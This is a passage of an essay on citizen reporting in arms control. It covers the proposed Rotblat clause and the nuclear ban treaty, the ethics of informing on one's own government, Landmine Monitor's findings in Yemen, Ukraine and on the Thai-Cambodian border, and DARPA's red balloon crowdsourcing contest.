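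Two other provisions could help citizens, although the drafters seem to have had inspectors in mind. The first would put a visible tag and a bar code on every declared warhead, so a worker could recognise an untagged one as suspicious even while Russia and the United States were still allowed 1,000 each. The agency would also keep a registry of weapons and facilities, which the public could consult under rules that states would agree later. The second would require plans for closing weapons plants to include new jobs for the staff, possibly as inspectors with the agency.

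The drafters put square brackets around wording they had not all agreed on, and three of the bracketed passages concern informants. One would keep reports confidential until someone faced formal charges, and another would let the agency pay rewards. The third would limit immunity from arrest to people who reported "in good faith". That phrase would deny immunity to deliberate liars, but a government could also use it to arrest an honest engineer by claiming that the report was malicious.

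The immunity covers reports to the agency or to the government's own national authority. Vanunu and Mirzayanov went to newspapers, so it would not have protected them. If a government ignored the agency's ruling on an appeal, the agency would have no police to enforce it. The convention provides for sanctions and referral to the UN Security Council, but each of the five countries with a veto there has nuclear weapons.

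Costa Rica and Malaysia called the text a work in progress, and states never began negotiating it. Between the two versions, the German judge Dieter Deiseroth discussed the idea in "Societal Verification: Wave of the Future?", an essay in VERTIC's yearbook for 2000. He used "societal verification" to mean civil society's part in monitoring how states carry out treaties, and treated citizens' reports on their own government as one important element. His definition can include organisations with no inside knowledge. *Supporting Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* (2015), which summarises the model convention, uses the term only for citizen reporting.

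### The Rotblat clause

In December 2016 the UN General Assembly called for negotiations on a treaty to ban nuclear weapons. About 130 states took part, none of them nuclear-armed. A UN working group had already listed possible ways to verify such a treaty, including citizen reporting. The list, as Mian and colleagues describe it, matches the model convention's summary almost item for item, so the working group probably took the idea from the convention.

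Mian and colleagues urged the negotiators to include a "Rotblat clause", which would have required states to pass laws obliging all citizens to report possible prohibited activities and protecting those who did. The group thought insiders' information would be especially important for exposing research and development. Satellite photographs cannot show some weapons research, such as computer modelling.

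The three researchers also proposed the clause in a paper dated 22 June 2017 for the conference. On 7 July, the conference adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) without it. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century*, which Mian and Glaser co-wrote, does not explain the omission.

The clause may have failed largely because the paper came from outside government and arrived near the end of the talks. The negotiators had also disagreed about how the treaty should deal with verification. All but seven of the participating states already had comprehensive safeguards agreements with the IAEA in force, so many delegates may have seen little need for another check on their own countries. It is unclear whether any government supported the clause or spoke against it. Its failure is fairly weak evidence that states object to citizen reporting, because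 they may never have considered the idea seriously.

### Since the treaty

The treaty came into force on 22 January 2021, according to the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). Article 5 requires each party to prevent and suppress prohibited activities by people under its jurisdiction, with criminal penalties if necessary, but it does not mention a duty to report them. Philippe and Mian (2022), in *The TPNW and nuclear disarmament verification*, suggest that a nuclear-armed state that joins should write a Rotblat clause into its own law. They expect such a state to have changed its whole view of security and think verification should let it demonstrate the change. Ritchie (2022), in *Constructing verification*, also expects the process to be cooperative, because the state would no longer value its weapons much.

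A national law would not require another treaty negotiation. Passing one would also suggest that a government meant to comply, since a government that planned to cheat would be taking a risk by inviting its scientists to report. But a later government could repeal the law, and people would need somewhere to send their reports. The treaty leaves it to a "competent international authority" to verify that a nuclear-armed state has disarmed, and as of 2022 the parties had not chosen one. Informants will have little to report if a state really has changed as much as Philippe and Mian expect. They would matter more if the change was partly a pretence, or if new leaders wanted the weapons back.

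It is unclear whether the treaty's parties have discussed the clause at their later meetings. One of the people who wrote the clause has remained close to the treaty's work. *Key Findings and Recommendations from the TPNW Scientific Advisory Group* (Mian and Kütt 2025) presented the group's advice shortly before the parties met in March 2025. In May 2026, when *Preparing for the First Review Conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition* (Brown 2026) assessed how the parties were carrying out the treaty, no nuclear-armed state had joined. The parties have therefore had no urgent need to decide how the citizens of such a state should report a hidden weapon.

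## Is it right to make citizens report on their own government?

A Rotblat clause would oblige people to report violations and would protect those who did. Whether that is fair depends on four easily confused questions: whether citizens may report, whether they must, whether the state may punish those who stay silent, and whether payment corrupts reporting. A person can consistently answer yes to the first question and no to the rest.

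### Loyalty to mankind

Rotblat based his moral argument on how loyalties grow. People are loyal to their families, professions and nations, and each new loyalty usually extends the older ones without replacing them. He thought loyalty to a larger group takes precedence because it can give all its members more security. Nuclear weapons threaten the whole species, so he wanted people to develop a loyalty to mankind. He wrote that people would forget their national differences at once if Martians attacked the Earth, and he thought a man-made threat should unite them too. He also distrusted the codes of silence that loyalty produces, such as schoolchildren's practice of ostracising anyone who tells tales, which mostly helps the bullies.

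The argument is weakest where it moves from security to the claim that loyalty to mankind should come before loyalty to the nation. A nation earns some of its citizens' loyalty by protecting them with police, courts and an army. Mankind has only the United Nations, which Rotblat hoped would become much stronger. Until it does, people who put mankind first are loyal to a group that can do little to protect them.

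The case for reporting does not depend on this loyalty, however. Most people accept some duty to prevent the killing of strangers when they can, and one warhead could kill hundreds of thousands. How much that duty requires depends on how likely a report is to prevent any deaths and how much the person making it stands to lose.

Rotblat also argued that a reporting law would only back up an agreement the government had already made on its citizens' behalf. In the United States a ratified treaty is part of the supreme law of the land, so officials who hide banned weapons are breaking their own country's law. In Britain a treaty changes domestic law only when Parliament passes an act, so the argument depends on the national legislation that Rotblat wanted. The argument answers much of the charge of betrayal, because the informant is upholding a state commitment that the officials are breaking.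 It is weaker if the legislature later votes to keep the weapons.

### Promises and democratic authority

Philosophers have written a good deal about government whistleblowing, especially since 2013, when the contractor Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Boot (2018), in *No Right to Classified Public Whistleblowing*, argues that an official who leaks state secrets to the public breaks a promise of secrecy, neglects a duty of office, and takes over a decision that belongs to elected representatives, and that leaking is therefore wrong unless weightier reasons justify it.

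In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, Delmas (2015) gives promises less weight, since how far a promise binds depends partly on what it covers. She also rejects the argument that whistleblowing is wrong because it is disloyal. People can break the law out of love for their country, and their motives don't settle whether they acted rightly. This weakens the appeal to special obligations. An engineer may well owe more to her fellow citizens than to foreigners, but it is hard to see why that includes helping officials keep weapons they told those citizens they had given up.

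The argument from democratic authority is stronger. The political theorist Rahul Sagar objects that when officials leak secrets, decisions about national security are "effectively being made by private actors" whom nobody elected. Delmas largely agrees, and calls such leaks "political vigilantism". But all three writers think that leaks are sometimes justified. Sagar (2013) concludes in *Secrets and Leaks* that the public should be sceptical of leaks but must tolerate them, because nothing else credibly checks the executive.

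A treaty with a reporting clause largely answers this objection. Legislators who ratify it have decided that citizens may give this kind of secret to the body the treaty names. Boot doesn't extend his criticism to reports made to authorised outside bodies, and many countries already protect such reports by law. A citizen who used the clause would be doing what the voters' representatives had allowed, while the officials hiding the weapons would be overriding the voters' decision.

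Without a clause, a confidential report to inspectors is in one way harder to defend than a leak to a newspaper. Delmas justifies leaks largely because they let the public debate what its government is doing, and a private letter to an inspectorate does not inform the public. Such a letter also seems closer to treason under a definition Delmas discusses, from the legal scholar Youngjae Lee, of treason as undermining the resources a state needs to protect itself. The clause therefore helps to justify reporting morally, as well as shielding people from prosecution.

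### When only one side's citizens speak

Melman doubted that Soviet citizens would report, which raises the possibility that a treaty would disarm only the more open side. In the earlier example, the chance of exposure was 88 per cent for an American violation and 29 per cent for a Soviet one. If both governments cheated and the chances were independent, there would be a 62 per cent chance that only the American violation was exposed and about a 3 per cent chance that only the Soviet one was. In the first case, the United States would lose its hidden weapons while the Soviet Union kept its own.

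An American engineer who cared about her neighbours would have a real reason to hesitate. But she would have no way of knowing whether the Soviet government was keeping the treaty, and if it was, the American weapons would be the threat. The objection seems to me a better reason for the open state to demand more access before it signs than for its citizens to keep quiet afterwards. If people in every country stayed silent in case the other side was cheating, reporting would protect nobody.

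### East Germany's informers

The objection about trust is that a duty to report could create a society of informers. East Germany is the best-studied example. By 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 189,000 unofficial collaborators, or about one for every 90 citizens, according to the Bundesarchiv's *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS*. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported the previous estimate of 174,000. The collaborators spied on colleagues, friends and fellow pupils.

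Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, measured how the Stasi's informers affected people. East Germany ran almost everything from Berlin, but the Stasi let each district office decide how to watch its territory. Counties on either side of a district border therefore had the same national government but could have quite different numbers of informers. The economists compared such counties, predicting each county's density of informers from the density in the rest of its district so that local peculiarities would not distort the results. They used surveys of people who had lived in these counties just before the Berlin Wall fell.

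One more Stasi informer for roughly every 700 people lowered trust in strangers by a tenth of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect. But the surveys measured trust in 2003 and 2008, well over a decade after the Stasi was disbanded. The same increase cut people's income by 84 euros a month and raised the share of time they spent unemployed by 1.4 percentage points.

A treaty inspectorate would rely on volunteers and want to know about weapons, whereas the Stasi chose its informers, generally turned volunteers away, and had its informers report regularly on other people's private lives. The inspectorate would also hear from far fewer people. The earlier example of false reports assumed one a year for every 100,000 adults, and the Stasi had more than a thousand times as many informers for the same number of adults. Reports to the inspectorate would probably cluster in a few industries,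 though.

Some proposals resemble the Stasi's use of informers more than others do. Rotblat thought scientists could keep his register of specialists "without appearing to spy on one's colleagues", which is optimistic. A law that punished silence would also make people wary of one another, because anyone who overheard an odd remark would have to report it or risk prosecution. An appeal to duty does not guarantee a good cause either, since the Bundesarchiv lists a sense of duty among the motives of Stasi informers.

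### Whether an engineer may report a suspicion

Suppose an engineer maintains the ventilation at a military depot. Her country has joined a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons, but it jails people who tell outsiders about military sites. One bunker has its own guards and radiation alarms but is missing from the country's declaration. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance it holds warheads, and she can't prove anything.

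She would fail Sagar's evidence test for a justified leak. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Politics* lists three tests: the leak must concern an abuse of public authority, rest on "clear and convincing evidence", and not threaten public safety disproportionately. The evidence test makes sense for leaks to the press, because nobody can take back a published secret. Boot gives the example of Morton Seligman, who leaked decoded Japanese naval messages to a journalist during the Second World War. The resulting article could have alerted Japan that the Americans had broken its code. An inspectorate, however, can check a bunker discreetly, and a mistaken report may lead to nothing worse than a wasted visit. An honest and specific suspicion should therefore be enough to justify reporting to one.

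Sagar also wants leakers to give their names, so that the public can judge their motives. He makes an exception for rare cases of gross wrongdoing, according to a review in the New Statesman (2013). In his chapter *Should We Rely on Whistleblowers?*, he concedes that people who fear retaliation have little incentive to identify themselves. The engineer has a good case for staying anonymous, since inspectors can look inside the bunker whatever her motives are.

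Delmas would have her try lawful channels first, unless they were useless, and limit the harm she might do. Asking her commander about the bunker could get her arrested and give him time to empty it, so she may skip that step. She should tell the inspectors where the bunker is and what she saw, but leave out the depot's conventional weapons. Delmas thinks a dictatorship has little or no claim on her silence. Democracies jail informants too, as happened to Vanunu, and in a democracy she may report if the treaty clause answers the objection about democratic authority.

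Whether the law should give her a right to do so is a separate question. Boot argues that there can be no legal right to leak secrets to the public, because it would be a right to break the law. A reporting clause avoids this contradiction by making the report lawful. For leaks with no such clause, *The Feasibility of a Public Interest Defense for Whistleblowing* (Boot 2019) proposes a defence in court for people who served the public interest, had no better option and kept the harm to a minimum. Boot recognises that people may stay silent if they can't tell whether the defence covers them. The engineer wouldn't know whether it covered her until after her arrest.

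Some governments drop awkward prosecutions, as Britain did with Katharine Gun, a translator who had leaked a memo about spying on UN delegations. Oxford Political Review's *Breaking Ranks* (2026) objects that relying on such decisions "leaves the fox to mind the henhouse".

### Whether she must report it

Delmas (2014), in *The Civic Duty to Report Crime and Corruption*, argues that people have a duty to report to the authorities only if the wrong is genuine and the authorities have the will and power to hold wrongdoers to account. The first condition rules out the denunciations that Nazi and Soviet officials encouraged, many of which concerned harmless acts or opinions, but a hidden warhead would meet it. The second condition is more doubtful, because an inspectorate might expose the warhead but be unable to keep the engineer who reported it out of prison. Delmas treats the protection of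 informants as a good measure of whether authorities deserve reports.

A rough calculation shows why someone might still think she has a duty. Suppose that, if the warheads are there, her report has a 50 per cent chance of leading inspectors to them. Suppose also that leaving them hidden adds a one in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people. The report would then save, on average,

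0.3 × 0.5 × 1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 15 lives

If she has a 40 per cent chance of going to prison for ten years, she loses four years on average. The numbers are guesses, but anyone who simply adds up harms would have to change them a great deal to conclude that she should stay silent.

Most people don't think morality demands this much. They admire someone who runs into a burning house to save strangers, but they don't blame someone who stays outside. Delmas writes that ordinary citizens can't have a moral obligation to risk their lives to report crime. The engineer's family would also suffer, while nearly all the benefit would go to people who took no risk. The governments that wrote the treaty could have reduced her risk by arranging a way out of the country. If they didn't, it would be unfair for them to tell her she had to report.

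But by keeping the bunker's air dry, the engineer may be helping to keep the warheads usable, which gives her more responsibility than a passing cyclist who noticed the guards. A physicist who serviced the warheads would have even more, and would know what they were. The engineer has a strong reason to report, but nobody could fairly blame her for staying silent. Her silence would be much harder to excuse if she could first get her family safely abroad.

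### Whether the state may punish silence

A moral duty need not be a legal one. Delmas gives the example of someone who has useful information but ignores a public alert about a missing child. Others would rightly blame that person, whether or not the law required a response.

Bohn wanted to make it a crime not to report violations. An engineer who knew of one could then be imprisoned by the current government for reporting it, or by the next government for staying silent. Many of the people tried under the next government would be people whom the old one had frightened into silence.

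The law would also have to specify how sure a person must be before silence is a crime. If it covered only people who knew of a violation, the engineer could not be prosecuted, and neither could anyone who deliberately avoided finding out. If it also covered people who only suspected one, they would report anything odd to protect themselves, adding to the false reports that worried Portnoy.

A narrower duty is easier to defend. Delmas notes that doctors and nurses must report gunshot wounds to the authorities. This duty comes with the job and concerns something they can plainly see. The nearest equivalents under an arms treaty are the officials who sign the declaration and the directors of weapons sites. They chose those posts, know or can find out the facts, and can often refuse to take part in a violation before anyone needs to report it.

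### Whether rewards corrupt reporting

Rotblat preferred that people report out of a sense of moral duty. Delmas replies that motives affect how much praise people deserve, but not whether they have a duty to report. The United States paid the banker Bradley Birkenfeld $104 million for exposing wrongdoing at a Swiss bank, and Delmas thinks such payments help to make up for what people lose by reporting. An engineer's true report would be just as useful to inspectors if the motive were money.

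Rewards can still encourage lies, and they can make colleagues suspect that anyone might betray them for money. Paying only after inspectors confirm a report would remove much of the incentive to lie. But if the engineer made an honest mistake, she could end up in prison with nothing. She should therefore receive compensation for lost wages, legal costs and her family's support, even if the bunker was empty. This would only replace what she had lost, so liars would gain little from it. A prize on top would not make it wrong for her to report, but it is harder to justify when compensation would be enough.

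### A right for everyone and a duty for some

The fairest arrangement is probably to give everyone a legal right to report an honest suspicion to the inspectorate, even if it proves wrong. Only the officials responsible for declarations and weapons sites should have a legal duty to report, and the law should excuse them if reporting would have put them or their families in serious danger. Everyone else's moral duty to report would be stronger the more they knew, the more they had contributed to the violation, and the better the inspectorate could protect them.

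A defender of a general duty could reply that a right to report leaves informants exposed to their colleagues' anger, because they chose to report and can't say that the law required it. Rotblat thought legal backing would remove the stigma of disloyalty. This is a good argument that a right alone does not fully answer. A treaty could call reporting a civic duty without punishing silence, as many countries do with voting, though colleagues might be less forgiving if they knew the informant had faced no penalty for staying quiet.

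The defender could also argue that if a state can conscript people to fight a war, it can surely ask them to take a smaller risk to prevent one. Delmas observes that civic duties such as military service can require significant sacrifices. But an army trains and equips its conscripts, spreads the danger among many of them, and usually supports their families. The engineer would be acting alone against the state that was supposed to protect her. If an inspectorate could get her out of the country and provide for her family, her situation would be much more like a conscript's, and the argument over a general duty would be more evenly balanced.

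The defender's last reply is that excusing people in danger rewards cruelty, because a government could release its citizens from the duty by threatening them severely enough. That is true, and uncomfortable. But insisting on the duty would probably produce few extra reports in such a country, because people would fear their own police far more than a penalty in a treaty.

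## Civil society monitors since 1999

Since 1999 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a network of organisations active in more than 100 countries, has checked whether governments are keeping the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. It publishes its findings in an annual report, *Landmine Monitor*. Its researchers mostly collect what governments, journalists, deminers and soldiers have already made public, and anyone who tells them more does so voluntarily. Other groups have tried the same approach with biological and nuclear weapons.

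### A treaty without inspectors

The Mine Ban Treaty prohibits antipersonnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or comes near them. Members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer these mines, and have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear mined land. By late 2025, 94 members had destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025).

No international inspectorate checks any of this. Members send the UN an annual declaration of their stocks, minefields and progress. A member that suspects another can ask for an explanation through the UN Secretary-General, and if the answer is unsatisfactory, the members can vote to send a fact-finding mission. But having to accuse another government openly discourages members from using this procedure, as it does with challenge inspections. Human Rights Watch (2013) noted that nobody had formally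 used the procedure in the treaty's first fourteen years.

The ICBL, which had shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize for helping to bring about the treaty, created Landmine Monitor in June 1998 to provide independent reporting alongside governments' declarations. Governments pay for much of the work. In 2025 the donors were nine governments, the Holy See and some private supporters. The United States, which has never joined the treaty, paid only for research on subjects such as casualties and clearance, not for judgements about who was breaking the ban. The 2025 edition still noted that the American transfer of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in 2024 contradicted Washington's stated policy.

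### How the researchers reach a finding

More than a dozen researchers cover over thirty countries, with help from local campaigners. They compare each government's declaration with press reports, photographs, soldiers' posts on social media, the government's public statements and what its officials tell them. The editors, ICBL staff and a committee of five non-governmental organisations review the results, and governments can send corrections. The ICBL does not send researchers into war zones, and says that the Monitor is not a technical verification system or a formal inspection regime.

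Determining who laid a mine is often the hardest part, but the type of mine can help. Ukraine has never stockpiled the Russian PMN-4, so finding one in a Ukrainian field is evidence that Russian forces laid it. Both countries stockpile the PFM-1, a small plastic mine that rockets can scatter, so investigators need other evidence to determine who used it.

They found such evidence around the Ukrainian city of Izium, where PFM-1 mines landed near Russian military positions in 2022. Human Rights Watch interviewed more than 100 people there after Ukrainian forces retook the city. Photographs of the rockets showed handwriting in Ukrainian and the name of an organisation linked to Kyiv. The Monitor found credible information that Ukraine, a member of the treaty, had used the mines. Ukraine said in 2024 that its security service was investigating their use by "unidentified military personnel", but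 it has not reported a result.

The Monitor is not fully independent of its sources. Human Rights Watch helped to found the ICBL, sits on the committee that reviews the Monitor, and gathered much of the evidence on Izium. If Human Rights Watch made a mistake, the Monitor might well repeat it. In this case, however, a UN commission of inquiry also found that Ukrainian forces had probably used such mines.

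Casualty counts can change a lot as reports arrive. In June 2026, Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2026) published a provisional count of 745 casualties in Myanmar for 2025. By November the count had risen to 1,891, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), while the count for Syria had stayed at 1,602. A low early count may therefore only reflect slow reporting.

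Some governments are frank about using mines. In 2019 a Myanmar defence official told the Monitor that small army units laid mines around their camps. Myanmar has not joined the treaty, so the official was not admitting a violation. Treaty members have more reason to deny using mines, which makes Yemen's answer more unusual.

### Yemen, 2011 to 2016

In the summer of 2011, during the uprising against President Ali Abdullah Saleh, two brigades of Yemen's Republican Guard set up camps at Bani Jarmooz, north-east of the capital. That autumn a local man named Abdullah Mohammed watched through binoculars as 10 to 15 soldiers laid mines in a river bed where village children played. He and three friends later searched for the mines with sticks. In November he was trying to clear some when one exploded and injured him.

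In June 2012 a brigade commander reportedly told a meeting about a local truce that his forces had planted 8,000 mines around their camp. A Yemeni organisation, Yemen Rights, published this account in April 2013, about eighteen months after Mohammed saw the soldiers. Human Rights Watch visited with the group that month and interviewed victims, and a freelance journalist found other residents who had watched the mines being laid. Human Rights Watch wrote to the defence minister in May. A few days later, as the treaty's members met, ICBL (2013) called on Yemen to investigate and prosecute those responsible.

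In November 2013 the prime minister's office admitted that a "violation" had occurred, the first time any member had admitted using the mines, according to Human Rights Watch (2013). The admission was probably easier because Saleh had left office and his successor was breaking up the Republican Guard. Similarly, Russia admitted the Soviet biological weapons programme only after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

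Much less happened after the admission. Yemen sent the treaty's president an interim report in March 2014, with plans to clear the mines and help victims. But Human Rights Watch (2014) found that nobody had cleared or fenced the land, no one had been punished, and at least seven more civilians had become victims since the previous April. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Mine Ban Policy* records that a military prosecutor had opened an investigation by June. Houthi rebels then seized the area. In October 2016 a committee of the treaty's members was still asking Yemen for news of the investigation.

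Villagers, victims and a local group supplied most of the published evidence. Apart from the commander's reported remark, none of it is known to have come from the soldiers who laid the mines. The violation could be discovered without an insider because the mines lay where people farmed and herded sheep.

If the commander's figure was right, the 22 casualties known by April 2014 amount to about one for every 360 mines. Suppose each mine had that chance of hurting somebody, independently of the others. By this rough calculation, a field of 1,000 mines would have had a 94 per cent chance of causing at least one casualty in the same period, compared with 24 per cent for a field of 100. The real chances depend on where people walk and how many mines the soldiers actually laid, but casualties are likely to reveal a large minefield among villages.

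Yemen declared in April 2002 that it had destroyed all its antipersonnel mines except those it kept for training. In November 2006, another 30,000 turned up in an old military warehouse that was being turned into a tourist site. These made up more than a quarter of the roughly 108,000 mines that Yemen says it has destroyed. The mines found in the ground at Bani Jarmooz included a Hungarian type that Yemen had never declared. Human Rights Watch could conclude only that either the 2002 declaration was wrong or Yemen had acquired more mines since. Monitors could show that Yemen's declared list did not account for the mines in the ground, but they could not show where the extra mines had come from or how many remained.

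### Withdrawals and new use, 2025–2026

The treaty has recently lost members for the first time. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving because of the growing military threat on their borders with Russia and Belarus, and in April Finland announced that it also planned to leave. The three Baltic states' withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have said they will start making antipersonnel mines. Lebanon has joined, and MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) puts the membership at 162.

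Publicity did not stop the withdrawals. The Monitor reported that the commanders of the Latvian and Estonian armed forces had both advised in 2024 that their countries did not need to leave the treaty, and the ICBL collected more than 80,000 signatures against the withdrawals. Monitors rely on governments' reluctance to look like violators, but a government that gives notice and leaves lawfully isn't violating the treaty, and it may not be embarrassed to leave if its voters fear an invasion.

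Mines on a border deter an invader better if the invader knows about them. The governments that withdrew therefore had a reason to act openly, and their withdrawals don't show that monitoring had made secret cheating too risky. By contrast, a government that wanted a hidden nuclear weapon for use in a crisis might prefer to stay in a treaty and cheat secretly.

In July 2025 Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty for the duration of its war with Russia, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and doesn't let a member leave during an armed conflict. Landmine Monitor has since found growing signs, some of them in videos that soldiers posted, that Ukrainian forces use antipersonnel mines. Russia, which never joined the treaty, has used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mines in Ukraine since 2022.

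The Thai-Cambodian border is a harder test, because both countries belong to the treaty. In July 2025 mines injured Thai soldiers on patrol, and Thailand said that Cambodian forces had recently laid them. The second explosion, on 23 July, preceded four days of fighting between the two armies. Thailand then formally asked for clarification under the treaty, and Cambodia replied through the Secretary-General in October. Cambodia had already said publicly that the mines were old and on its own side of the border, and that nobody had carried out a credible independent investigation.

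A British mine expert judged from photographs that the mines had been in the ground for a few months at most, which counts against Cambodia's account of their age. But ABC News reports that the 2026 edition of *Landmine Monitor* still attributes the mines to unconfirmed actors. The monitors could not say who was responsible more than a year later, even though they had victims, photographs and the mines themselves as evidence. Their caution is sensible when an accusation could help to restart a war.

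The 2026 edition recorded 6,929 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2025, the highest figure since 2020. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links the toll partly to new use, production and acquisition of mines. The figure is a poor measure of members' compliance with the treaty, however. About half the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which are not members, and the rise in Syria came largely from people returning home to land that was already dangerous.

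Cuts to mine clearance and victim assistance could also leave the Monitor with less information, because its researchers rely on deminers and aid groups for much of it. International funding for this work fell by 5 per cent in 2024, to $761 million, and five donors provided 62 per cent of it. UN News (2025) quotes the Monitor's funding specialist, Ruth Bottomley, as saying that the United States imposed a freeze across the sector in 2025. It is unclear how far this affected the Monitor's own budget, and the ICBL still listed the United States as a supporter that November.

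### Monitors for other weapons

The ICBL's method carried over easily to cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Some fail to explode and, like mines, lie in fields where people find and photograph them. *Cluster Munition Monitor*, published since 2010, covers the 2008 treaty banning these weapons and shares its organisation and much of its staff with *Landmine Monitor*.

The BioWeapons Prevention Project, a network of non-governmental organisations, launched the *BioWeapons Monitor* in 2010 to do something similar for the Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers described the laboratories, defence research and relevant laws of a limited group of countries, mainly from open sources. The *Monitor* produced several editions but did not become a permanent annual survey. A list of high-security laboratories helps check a government's declarations, but it can't show what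 the scientists inside intend, and Biopreparat, for example, would have looked from the outside like the pharmaceutical organisation it claimed to be.

Norwegian People's Aid, which also clears mines, has published the *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor* since 2018. It compares the conduct of every state, including those outside the nuclear ban treaty, with the treaty's prohibitions. Much of that conduct is public. For example, some American allies host nuclear weapons or endorse their possible use on the allies' behalf, and the *Monitor* has argued that these states act against the ban on assisting or encouraging prohibited activities. It uses outside experts' estimates for the size of arsenals.

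| | Scope | Main evidence | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Landmine Monitor* | All states | Declarations, witnesses, victims, recovered mines | Annual since 1999 |
| *Cluster Munition Monitor* | All states | Declarations, witnesses, victims, unexploded bombs | Since 2010 |
| *BioWeapons Monitor* | Selected countries | Declarations, publications, known laboratories | Several editions from 2010 |
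| *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor* | All states | Laws, policies, public conduct, expert estimates | Since 2018 |

Monitors of biological and nuclear weapons rely more on government statements because they have so little physical evidence of what governments do. They can establish that a state has missed a deadline, contradicted itself or openly helped an ally with a banned weapon. Such findings are useful. Greece was still holding mines in 2025 that it should have destroyed by 2008, and the Monitor has kept reporting the failure. But these methods may not detect a secret warhead, because the government hiding it can publish a consistent declaration and pass the same laws as everyone else.

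Satellite images and online data help outsiders see more, but they rarely show what is inside a building. A permanent monitor could help with insider reports by giving people a known contact and comparing their accounts with years of declarations. This would be riskier than the ICBL's current work, because a local group that published an engineer's account of a warhead store could be prosecuted along with her. A campaign group can help publicize her report, but it can't grant her immunity or asylum.

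## Crowdsourcing and smartphones, from 2009

A campaign group such as the ICBL needs trained researchers and years of patience. After 2009 some American officials, inspired in large part by a contest involving balloons, hoped that far more ordinary people could help check compliance with treaties, using their phones and social media accounts. Most of these people would know no secrets, so they would not have to betray anyone.

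### The balloon contest

On 5 December 2009 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, moored ten red weather balloons in public places across the United States. It offered $40,000 to the first team to report where all ten were. According to *Time Critical Social Mobilization* (Pickard, Rahwan and colleagues, 2010), a senior government imagery analyst had called the task impossible by conventional intelligence methods. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found all ten in 8 hours and 52 minutes.

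The MIT team had heard about the contest only a few days earlier, so it paid people for recruiting others as well as for finding balloons. It set aside $4,000 for each balloon. The finder would get $2,000, the person who had recruited the finder $1,000, the person before that $500, and so on. *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge* (2011) gives the example of Alice, who recruits Bob, who recruits Carol, who recruits Dave, who spots a balloon:

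$2,000 + $1,000 + $500 + $250 = $3,750

The remaining $250 goes to charity. For a chain of *n* people, the total is

$4,000 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ)

This is always less than $4,000, so the team could not owe more than the prize, however long the chains grew.

If the finder had received the whole $4,000, people would have had a reason not to tell their friends, who might find the balloon first. Under the MIT scheme, recruiting friends gave people more chances to be paid, and even someone abroad could earn money by recruiting someone who found a balloon. The team signed up almost 4,400 people in about 36 hours.

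Dave could have exploited the scheme by inventing a friend, recruiting him and reporting the balloon in his name, which would have raised Dave's share from $2,000 to $3,000. Pickard and colleagues found no sign that anyone had succeeded in doing this. Informants would face a more serious problem, because the organisers have to record who recruited whom. Secret police who got hold of those records could trace the whole network.

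The recruitment chains also tended to die out, because each member recruited only 0.8 other people on average. The team reached its size only because it had 845 starting points. An inspectorate with a handful of contacts in a closed country could not expect the same growth.

Other teams did well without paying anyone. A team from the Georgia Tech Research Institute promised to give the prize to charity and found nine balloons, which gives some support to Rotblat's preference for moral motives over rewards. A team from several university information schools found six, five of them by searching public websites and Twitter posts. It located one from details that a rival team had leaked by mistake. Searching public sources required no rewards or recruits, and arms control specialists later came to prefer this approach.

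### False sightings

Most of the reports that reached the MIT team were wrong. *Verification in Referral-Based Crowdsourcing* (Naroditskiy, Rahwan and colleagues, 2012) counts 124 false reports out of 186, while *Reflecting on the DARPA Red Balloon Challenge* puts the accurate ones at 30 to 40 out of more than 200. Some people had made honest mistakes, and others belonged to rival teams and later told the MIT researchers they had enjoyed sending false information.

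The team had no time to build software to sort the reports, so it looked for inconsistencies. Members compared each sender's internet address with the balloon's reported location. Honest witnesses described the same spot in different ways, by street address or nearby landmark, whereas hoaxers tended to send identical locations. Genuine photographs usually showed a DARPA banner and attendant, which the agency had not announced beforehand. One picture of a balloon over Brown University was a doctored copy of an image from DARPA's own website, according to Scientific American.

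Naroditskiy and colleagues worked out how a team could get its recruiters to do this checking. Recruiters would pay a penalty for passing on a false report, and would check a report if the check cost less than the penalty multiplied by the chance that the report was false. A $20 check needs a penalty of more than $30 if two reports in three are false, but more than $2,000 if only one in a hundred is, because recruiters who skip the check would then rarely be penalised. The method would work badly for reports on a weapons programme, because an engineer would have to tell the recruiter the secret before the inspectorate heard it.

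Later contests had similar problems. In the State Department's Tag Challenge of March 2012, teams had a day to find and photograph five people playing suspects in five cities in North America and Europe. The winning team found three. *Impossible by Conventional Means* (Rutherford, Cebrian and colleagues, 2020) reports that opponents sabotaged the team's website and impersonated the team on social media. It describes misinformation and sabotage as inevitable in such searches.

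The balloons were also much easier to find than hidden weapons would be. DARPA announced that there were ten, placed them within sight of a road, and told the teams which of their guesses were right. Inspectors looking for illegal missiles would not know whether there were any. The Nuclear Threat Initiative contrasts the contest with the search for Osama bin Laden, in which a reward that it puts at $50 million brought no informant forward in more than ten years, which suggests that the people with the best information may be the least willing to share it.

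### Phones as sensors

Rose Gottemoeller had led the American negotiators on New START and by 2012 was the acting under secretary of state for arms control. In speeches that year she combined Rotblat's idea of societal verification with the lessons of the balloon contest. She imagined a "public verification challenge" in which a government would invite its citizens to use their phones to help prove that it was not hiding missiles in the woods. An international body would probably have to supervise.

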